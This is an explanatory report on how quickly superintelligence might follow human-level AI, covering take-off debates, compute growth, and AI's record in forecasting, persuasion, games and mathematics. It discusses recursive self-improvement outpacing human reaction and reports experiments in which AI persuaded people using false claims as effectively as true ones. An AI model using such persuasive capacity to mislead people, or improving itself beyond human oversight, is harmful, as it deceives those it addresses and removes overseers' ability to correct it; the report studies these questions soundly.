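# How quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI in specialised, high-value fields

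## Human-level AI, superintelligence and the time between them

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that matches a typical person at most cognitive tasks, meaning the non-physical parts of any job. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across virtually all cognitive fields. AI that far exceeds the best people in only one field or a few is a narrow superintelligence, and the word "superintelligence" alone does not cover it. An example is AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go but plays it better than any human. The take-off is the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, and the take-off speed is how long that period lasts.

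In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definitions, except that their superintelligence must outperform large groups of experts, not only individuals. They also point out that today's models already beat people at many tasks and fail at others, so a system that reaches human level at all of them will already be superhuman at many.

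The length of the take-off matters mainly because it determines how much time people have to notice what is happening and react. If it lasts ten or twenty years, laboratories can study systems slightly more capable than people before anyone builds far more capable ones, and governments can write rules and revise those that don't work. If it lasts a few weeks, nearly everything has to be ready beforehand, without trial runs. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this point about institutions, which rely on long deliberation and slow trial and error and would have time for neither. Speed also affects who gets to decide. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a gradual take-off leaves the outcome to the usual competition among states and companies, while in a sudden one whoever has the first such system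 controls the process. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during the take-off is more valuable than time before it, and that it would be worth starting the take-off sooner to make it last longer.

### Speed and continuity

Speed refers to how long the take-off lasts, and continuity to whether it contains jumps, which are advances much larger and more sudden than the earlier trend would suggest. A smooth take-off can still be fast, but people confuse the two ideas because "fast" brings a jump to mind. The Astral Codex Ten essay illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, at the same rate of growth, everything in society changes.

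Ability can also jump after slow progress. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software. An emulation that is 99% complete presumably has far less than 99% of a brain's abilities, so decades of steady work could end in a sudden gain. That gain would not determine how quickly abilities improved afterwards.

Writers also choose different start and end points for the period they measure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out Bostrom's distinction between a slow take-off (decades or centuries), a moderate one (months or years) and a fast one (minutes to days). Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured from AI that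 could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. Davidson estimates that AI at the 20% mark would add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output, and concedes that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and AI might already be transforming the world by 50%.

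Bostrom's interval begins roughly where Davidson's ends. Davidson's end point requires AI that performs every cognitive task as well as a human professional, which is a higher bar than the typical person's level, where Bostrom's interval begins. Davidson's median of about three years therefore covers the climb to human level. He separately guessed that going from there to superintelligence would take less than a year. Specialists also confuse the two intervals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, at one point describes Davidson's model as covering the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, which is Bostrom's interval.

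Both intervals concern what AI can do. How quickly its effect on the world grows is a separate matter, and the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish a "capabilities" take-off from an "impact" take-off. Sarma and colleagues describe the possibility that AI improves very rapidly inside a few laboratories while the economy outside barely changes, which would leave outsiders with little evidence of the progress.

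### The debate from 1965 to 2023

The idea of a rapid take-off dates from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He made a good guess that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but wrongly expected it to appear within the twentieth century. His argument gives a reason to expect acceleration, but no reason to expect the whole process to take a month rather than a century.

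In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how quickly AI would go from human level to superintelligence. They later collected their long series of blog posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), "foom" being slang for a very rapid rise. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in anything from hours to a few years. Hanson answered with the case of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, and understood what computers would be good for long before most people did. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without ever having become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was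 because a tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, which no small team, human or artificial, can supply alone.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to reduce the dispute to one quantity, the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further improvement an AI gets from using its improved thinking to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay; without that delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. If the return for AI is below one, improvement peters out (Yudkowsky's "fizzle"). If it is slightly above one, the world economy speeds up but people have some chance to react,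 which Yudkowsky took to be roughly Hanson's view. If it is well above one and the gains come back quickly, there is an explosion. The reactor shows that the delay in a feedback loop can matter as much as its strength, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as evidence about AI.

Bostrom's book put the same question as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both stay constant, intelligence rises in a straight line. If the system itself supplies the effort, so that effort grows in step with intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential and intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls as well, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the extreme case, called hyperbolic growth, intelligence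 would in theory reach infinity at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues note that in practice, frictions normally bend such a curve into an S-shape long before then. If recalcitrance rises as fast as the system's own effort, intelligence again rises in a straight line.

Much then depends on what Bostrom called the crossover, the point beyond which the system does most of the work of improving itself. He thought a fast or moderate take-off likely. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to his chapter, breaks the argument into ten steps and finds them unconvincing, especially the step that takes AI from human level to the crossover within minutes to years. In its example, Google makes web search 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next one arrives almost no sooner. The guide also doubts that easy gains, such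 as reading the whole internet or buying more hardware, would still be available when AI reached human level, because developers would probably have used them to get there.

The best-known case for gradual change comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, Christiano reasons that whenever someone can build an impressive thing, someone could have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would already have mattered a great deal. On this view, AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is excellent at it.

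Yudkowsky objected that some inventions, such as the nuclear bomb, have no half-working forerunner. He also argued that brain size grew by a similar factor from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees as from chimpanzees to humans, yet only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies constantly select for usefulness and would not leave such a large gain untouched. That reply weakens the analogy with primates but does not show that AI will improve smoothly, and Christiano himself still gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

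Christiano called his own view "slow take-off", a label that has caused confusion ever since. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that if weaker AI has large effects earlier, the "slow" world is further along than the "fast" one at any given date before take-off ends. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Separating speed from continuity makes it easier to distinguish the views of Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hanson. As *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises them, Yudkowsky expects both a feedback explosion and a jump, Christiano expects the explosion without the jump, and Hanson expects neither. Even Hanson expects an economy that doubles every few weeks or months.

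Bostrom never said how to measure intelligence, so nobody could put numbers into the ratio. Davidson's 2023 report used effective compute as a proxy, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. This let him estimate the length of the take-off from the distance to cover, measured in effective compute, and the speed of covering it. His best guess for the distance was that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He estimated the speed with a model of the economy in which AI takes over more research as it improves, which accelerates further progress. The method assumes that developers can reach human-level AI by enlarging and refining present techniques, and it leaves out shortages of data.

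### How developers train models, and how effective compute grows

Developers train current models in two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. After each guess, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions or more of internal numbers to make the right answer slightly more probable. Predicting text well requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, which the model acquires through this training. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of software, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works most easily on checkable tasks, which are those whose results a computer can test quickly and cheaply.

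Both stages consume computing power, and with more of it developers can train larger models on more text and more attempts. A better algorithm gets the same result from less. That is why it makes sense to multiply the two together. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of effective compute from three trends:

| What grows | Factor per year | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar (hardware) | 1.5 | Six decades |
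| Spending on AI hardware | 2.5 | The last decade |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 | The last decade |

Multiplying the factors gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year and regard as conservative. The threefold figure for algorithms comes partly from image recognition, where researchers tracked how much computation it took to match AlexNet, a landmark program of 2012. A newer estimate for modern models is about sixfold a year, which would raise the product to 22.5.

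If effective compute grew tenfold a year for ten years, it would increase by a factor of ten billion. For every copy of an AI running today, there could then be ten billion copies, more than the number of people alive. Spending cannot grow 2.5-fold a year forever, but even if it stayed flat, better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of running a fixed workload at least fourfold a year. At that fourfold rate, work that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

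Effective compute is an input, however, and nobody knows how much ability rises as it grows. Genewein and colleagues describe the two ends of the range. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth a year yields steady, unspectacular progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Davidson assumed that effective compute would grow by an average of about half an order of magnitude a year, excluding any help from AI, partly because he expected growth in spending to slow. At that rate, it would take eight years to cross a 10,000-fold gap. At the newer figure of tenfold growth a year, it would take four.

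### The argument for a fast transition

People who expect a fast transition believe AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them in most valuable fields within months or a few years. Their argument depends on six premises, the first five about what AI systems can do and the last about the work that gets done.

1. **Fields have headroom above people.** In mathematics, medicine, software and other valuable fields, the best human performance falls well short of the best possible performance.
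2. **Human-level AI starts with advantages of speed and number.** A system no more able than a person can still think faster than one, run as a great many copies at once, and pass on to all the copies what any of them learns.
3. **AI research is among the first fields in which AI surpasses people.** The work of designing, training and testing AI systems comes within reach early, before or alongside most other skilled work.
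4. **Neither diminishing returns nor scarce computing power stops the resulting feedback.** Better AI finds further improvements to AI, and continues to find them quickly even after the easy discoveries have gone and while experiments compete for chips.
5. **Gains carry over to other valuable fields.** Whatever makes AI superhuman at AI research, whether general ability or better methods of training, also makes it superhuman at such things as drug discovery and law, with little delay.
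6. **Superhuman skill turns into superhuman work.** The systems do whole jobs better and faster than people do them, including the steps that involve patients, courts, laboratories and customers, and do not merely outscore people on separate tasks.

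## What counts as superhuman in one field, and how much room there is above people

Each of the six premises compares AI with people, and the result depends on three choices. The first is the unit of comparison, which can be a task, a job or a field. A task is a single piece of work, such as reading one X-ray. A job is all the tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A field is everything that goes on in, say, radiology, including the invention of new methods. The second choice is the human bar, meaning which people the AI has to beat. The bar could be a typical worker, the best individual, or an organised group of experts, which can do things that no individual can, such as designing an airliner.

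Whether a system counts as superhuman also depends on the measure. A system might diagnose patients more accurately than a specialist on average but be less reliable, because it occasionally makes a gross error that no specialist would make. Another might draft contracts no better than a competent lawyer but finish in a minute for a few pence, which makes it superhuman only in speed and cost.

### How high different writers set the bar

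*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone is reached roughly when an AI company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

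Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for superintelligence. The system has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so about ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, that means outdoing 200,000 years of expert work in about one year. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could in theory meet any standard by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

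| Bar | Unit | People it compares AI with | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Most cognitive tasks | A typical person | Equal |
| SAR | AI research | The world's best researchers, without AI | Enough for a company to prefer the AI |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The top experts in each | Better, by any amount |
| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | Virtually all tasks | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Better, and about ten times faster |

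The test for SAR is what a company would prefer, so it combines quality, speed, cost and reliability. A company might prefer a vast number of tireless, fairly good AI researchers to a few brilliant people, and then SAR would arrive before any AI had ideas as good as the best person's. The test also compares AI with people working without it, although researchers at AI companies already use it. TED-AI requires more breadth but no particular margin over people, so a system slightly better than the top expert in every field would qualify.

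These differences can make people disagree about take-off speed even when they agree about the facts. Suppose that AI matches a typical person at most cognitive tasks in 2030, beats the top experts at virtually all of them in 2031, and outperforms whole research fields in 2036. Someone who ends the take-off at TED-AI will say it took one year, while someone who uses Genewein and colleagues' bar will say it took six.

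### Some hard cases

A chess engine is easy to classify as superhuman in its field, because it plays far better than any person and competitive chess involves little more than playing. It also passes a stricter test, "human obsolescence", which Genewein and colleagues consider and then set aside. Under this test, a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to the results. They set the test aside partly because they consider it misleading, since someone would still have to decide which results are worth having even if people could add nothing to the thinking.

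AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, is harder to classify. Genewein and colleagues count it as superhuman in a single domain, but people never predicted these shapes well by thinking about them. Biologists determined them by experiment, which can take months, so AlphaFold beats a laboratory method, mainly on speed and cost. Predicting shapes is also only one step in finding a drug, so AlphaFold is a narrow superintelligence if the field is structure prediction, but a very good tool if the field is drug discovery.

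Another case is a prover that settles conjectures but never poses a question of its own. Current systems are not far from this. Genewein and colleagues' list of work by frontier systems includes a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Such a prover may be better than any mathematician at proving things, but the job also includes deciding what is worth proving and inventing the concepts in which to state it. The prover clearly fails the SAR test for a mathematics department, because a department that kept only the prover would have no conjectures for it to settle.

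The last case, a person working with AI, is the most difficult because the human standard rises as AI improves. If AI is always compared with people who have the latest AI, it can at best match them, since they can pass on its answers. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by limiting the experts to tools available at a fixed date. Others think the assisted person is the right comparison and conclude that superintelligence is not a useful idea.

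Even people who doubt a fast take-off may accept that AI has passed some of these bars. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively, but calls the first part of the argument "*Narrow* Superintelligence Is Here Today". That is plainly right for chess and for predicting protein shapes. For mathematics, it depends on whether one means proving theorems or everything mathematicians do.

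### The argument that people are already near the limit

Premise 1 is that valuable fields leave plenty of room to do better than the best people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They consider chess an exception because it rewards fast calculation, which is a human weakness. They argue that most work doesn't require superhuman speed. When it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people automate the fast part with narrow tools and keep control of the whole.

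Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in many other areas, chance limits performance. Outcomes depend partly on things nobody could foresee, so even the best forecaster would be left with an "irreducible error", and people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They concede that these predictions are somewhat vague, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as impatience.

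For forecasting, a little algebra shows what irreducible error means. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. They write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract it from the forecast probability, and square the result. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Suppose that the true chance of an event is p, in the sense that the available information supports exactly that figure. A forecaster who says q can then expect a score of

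p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term disappears if the forecaster says p, but the first remains. For an event with a 90% chance, the first term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and no forecaster with the same information can expect to do better.

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. On ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, they scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121 (lower is better), according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). Nobody knows how much room that leaves above superforecasters, because nobody knows how predictable the events were. If every event had a 90% or a 10% chance of happening, superforecasters were within 0.006 of the best possible score, but there is much more room if someone who had done enough research could have been nearly certain about many of them.

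The irreducible part also depends on how much information a forecaster can gather and digest. Suppose a set of events all look 90% likely, but a month of reading would reveal that half of them are 99% likely and the other half 81%. That reading would lower the best achievable average score from 0.09 to about 0.082. A forecaster who can read that much about every question can therefore achieve a lower score than one who can't.

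Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study of the prediction markets of 2010, which found that they beat crude statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. This might mean that even the crude models were nearly as good as forecasts can get. The essay favours the opposite view, by about 70 to 30, and notes that the percentages measure a reduction in average error, not in how often the forecast is wrong. Such figures can understate progress because some error is unavoidable. If the irreducible score is 0.090 and a forecaster improves from 0.100 to 0.096, the total falls by 4%, but the avoidable part falls by 40%.

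### Limits on any intelligence

Some obstacles would stop a superintelligence as surely as they stop a person, and chaos is one of them. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially, and better reasoning cannot make up for imprecise measurements of those conditions. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about twenty days, because a factor of a thousand is roughly ten doublings. The next factor of a thousand adds another twenty days.

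Computational complexity has a similar effect. For some problems, the work required by known methods grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Genewein and colleagues add that these are often worst-case limits, and that approximate solutions tend to do well in practice. For example, a delivery firm can manage without finding the shortest possible route. Some of the limits are also conjectures, and AI has produced candidate refutations of one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast any program can solve certain logic problems.

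Performance is also limited by facts that nobody has collected. No amount of thought will reveal for certain how a new compound affects people who have never taken it, so somebody has to run a trial. Where simulations aren't accurate enough, as is often the case with organisms, economies and societies, the trial also takes as long as the process it studies. Even AIXI, a theoretical model of the best possible learner, needs data and makes some prediction errors. It considers every explanation of its observations that a computer could in principle work out, and favours the simpler ones. Averaged over all the worlds these explanations describe, it makes fewer prediction errors than any other learner, but no real computer could run it.

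These limits show that there are ceilings, but give little indication of how high they are. Genewein and colleagues concede that one cannot work out from such limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. The limits also don't show that people are anywhere near the ceiling. Chess has far too many possible games for any computer to search them all, yet engines beat every grandmaster. To find out how much room there is above people in a particular field, one has to look at what happens when AI reaches the human level there.

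### AI in forecasting tournaments

AI has recently reached that level in forecasting, or very nearly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, the scores of several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. Some of the test's questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. By July, a system from Cassi AI had become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The institute calls the overall result parity because the difference could easily be due to chance.

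The human baseline in this comparison is weaker than it sounds. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake, but the objection is fair and directly relevant to a prediction that specifies teams. The company also suspects that the leading systems rely on the market prices they are given. An earlier model's forecasts came close to copying those prices, with a correlation of 0.994.

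Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how many ForecastBench entrants did better on market questions than they would have by copying the market price. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse. After correcting for the number of comparisons, none had reliably done better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A market price pools the judgement of many people with money at stake, so it represents the performance of an organised group, and so far neither the best AI nor the best individuals have reliably beaten it.

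The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by recruiting new professional forecasters each season. In 2026 it compared ten of them with the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives their score for early 2026 as −1.25, with a margin of error from −4.87 to 2.37. According to a longer account by Metaculus, that season had 297 scored questions and 173 competing bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the latest score at −0.26, a gap far too small to tell which team was better.

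The answer also depends on whether teams or individuals are compared, even within that one season. As teams, people and bots were level. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in an open contest, the summer Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first. A high place in such contests can overstate a forecaster's skill, because many entrants answer only a few questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that came 33rd out of 1,130 people in the spring cup, but also 33rd out of the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

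Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting, and so far it hasn't. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be, which is premature for forecasting. Whether or not people are close to the limit, one would expect AI to catch up with them quickly, and the difference is whether it then stops or keeps improving. The two cases therefore look the same until about now. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to tell them apart, so the next few seasons should be much more informative than the last few.

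There are some reasons to expect bots to keep improving. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he has changed his mind. He thinks people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question. In terms of the formula, such a forecaster has a lower floor. He also thinks that AI systems are not close to their limit, because several of their faults look easy to fix, such as failing to open some web pages. That suggests present systems have room to improve, though not how much. No entrant on ForecastBench has beaten the market price, which suggests that the room may be small, at least on those questions.

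### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The gap is clearer in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among participants who had chatted about something else.

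| Persuader | Points moved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The 56 human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them practised for another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average, and the highest was 9.9.

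The researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed. Normally it answered almost at once with 294 words, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

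The AI's individual messages were no more persuasive than a champion debater's, but its conversations were much more persuasive, entirely because it was faster. This fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's general argument that speed matters in chess and a few other fields but not in most work, especially since they thought people were already near the limit in persuasion. Their specific prediction still stands, though, because it concerns persuading people to act against their own interests, and changing one's mind about a policy in a survey doesn't require that.

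The fourth experiment did involve money. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a fundraiser whose firm had collected for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted a similar test with a £20 bonus, arguing that people often give to charity of their own accord. Their objection seems reasonable, and it leaves open whether AI is unusually good at getting people to do things that harm them.

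The effects also faded. Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The AI's lead over people seems real, but if opinions mostly drift back, there may be a low limit on how much lasting change a single conversation with either can produce.

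How we describe these results again depends on the unit. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, puts current AI "well within the human range" and expects it to go well beyond that range, perhaps soon. Linch is writing about manipulation and social influence in general, so this doesn't contradict the experiments. A politician or a con artist may work on people for years, in person and through their friends, and nobody has compared AI with that.

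Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting and persuasion to make their case, so one would expect headroom to be scarcer there than in most fields. In software, one achievement that Genewein and colleagues list is the discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the widely used operating system, each of which would let an ordinary user take control of the machine. Programmers had been examining that code for decades. There was clearly room above what people had done, both there and in mathematics, where some problems stayed open until an AI solved them. This is a slightly weaker claim than saying there was room above what people could do, since ten thousand more programmers might have found the same flaws. Genewein and colleagues set the bar so high that the comparison would have to include those extra programmers.

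### Where a small edge is enough

Even if the sceptics are right that the best possible performance in some field is only slightly better than the best human one, a small advantage may be enough in a contest, where the aim is to beat the rival. Hackenburg and colleagues give the example of a close election, which the campaign that shifts opinion more can win.

Trading shows how a slight advantage compounds. Suppose a trader wins 52% of even-money bets and stakes 4% of their capital on each. In a typical run, the capital a little more than doubles over 1,000 bets and grows about 3,000-fold over 10,000, ignoring fees and the difficulty of placing ever larger bets. A person would need years to research 10,000 bets, but an AI could do it much sooner by running many copies of itself. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting two founders of forecasting companies.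 One said that his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting exchange Kalshi in seven months, and the other reported beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but these are founders' accounts of their own success, and people whose AI lost money have less reason to talk about it.

Profits like these are compatible with the finding that nobody reliably beats the market price on ForecastBench. The test scores a forecaster on every question, while a trader can choose from thousands of prices and bet only on the few that look wrong.

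In cyber defence the stakes are higher, and a slightly better system can decide whether an attacker gets in. The contest is lopsided because a defender has to close every way in, and missing one is enough to let an attacker through. Genewein and colleagues expect cheap AI to push both sides into using far more of it. They single out this kind of contest as one where last year's model may not be good enough, even if it is adequate for most other work.

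This kind of edge lasts only until the rival obtains an equally good system, and much of the winner's gain is the rival's loss. Medicine and mathematics are different, because diseases and open problems don't become harder when researchers get better tools. In those fields, a system that is 2% better than the best people is worth roughly 2% more, and AI can far surpass people only if there is a lot of room to improve on the best human work.

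## How quickly machines have gone from competent to superhuman in single fields

AI has only just matched the best human forecasters, but it has surpassed the best people in several other fields. The dates show how long AI took to cross the human range, from a beginner to the best person in a field. The upper part of that range, from an ordinary professional to the world's best, is the most relevant to take-off speed.

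### Board games and image recognition

Chess has the clearest record because Elo ratings put people and programs on one scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives the human range as about 800, for a beginner, to 2882, the highest rating anyone had reached. Programs played like beginners by the late 1950s and took about 49 years to pass the top of the range. The figure is about forty years if the endpoint is instead 1997, when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The top of the range has probably moved up, since the best players now learn from chess programs.

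If chess programs had improved at a steady pace, they would have gained about 42 points a year and taken nine years to get from 2500, the rating a player needs to become a grandmaster, to 2882. Getting from beginner to grandmaster took most of the half-century.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts beginner level before 1987 and superhuman level in 2017, more than 30 years later. But AlphaGo took less than two years to go from first beating a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015 to beating Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017.

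Progress in image recognition was even faster, though the test was narrower. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a program gets five guesses at what each one shows. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person, in about 2012, and three more years to match a practised one. Nobody sorts photographs into ImageNet's categories for a living, so the practised person was not the equivalent of a world champion, and the range of human ability on this test is probably narrow.

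| Field | Start | Finish | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, late 1950s | Superhuman, about 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Image recognition | Untrained person, about 2012 | Practised person, about 2015 | 3 years |

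The figures for draughts and StarCraft also come from AI Impacts. Progress continued past the human level in all three fields with detailed records. By 2020 the group had recorded a further 11 years of improvement in chess, five in image recognition and three in Go.

### Mathematics before September 2026

Specialised programs made most of these earlier advances, but in mathematics, general-purpose language models have crossed much of the human range within the last few years. In 2023 the best models still made mistakes multiplying long numbers, and they could contribute to research only as part of a larger system, such as Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model proposed short programs and an automatic scorer kept the best. That year FunSearch discovered a record-sized cap set, a collection of points with no three in a line, which gentic.news cites as a prominent early case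 of AI making progress on an open problem.

Models then succeeded at progressively harder school mathematics competitions. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 solved about 11 of the 15 problems in a selective American contest, where the company's previous model had solved fewer than two. That summer, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025, models from both companies scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

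Winning an Olympiad gold medal is easier than doing professional research, because the problems have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in an hour or two. Models next took on the open problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of them, varying widely in difficulty. In April 2026 gentic.news reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved five. On 20 May OpenAI announced that a model had settled the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946 and which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Smithsonian Magazine describes the solution as clever. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls it the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

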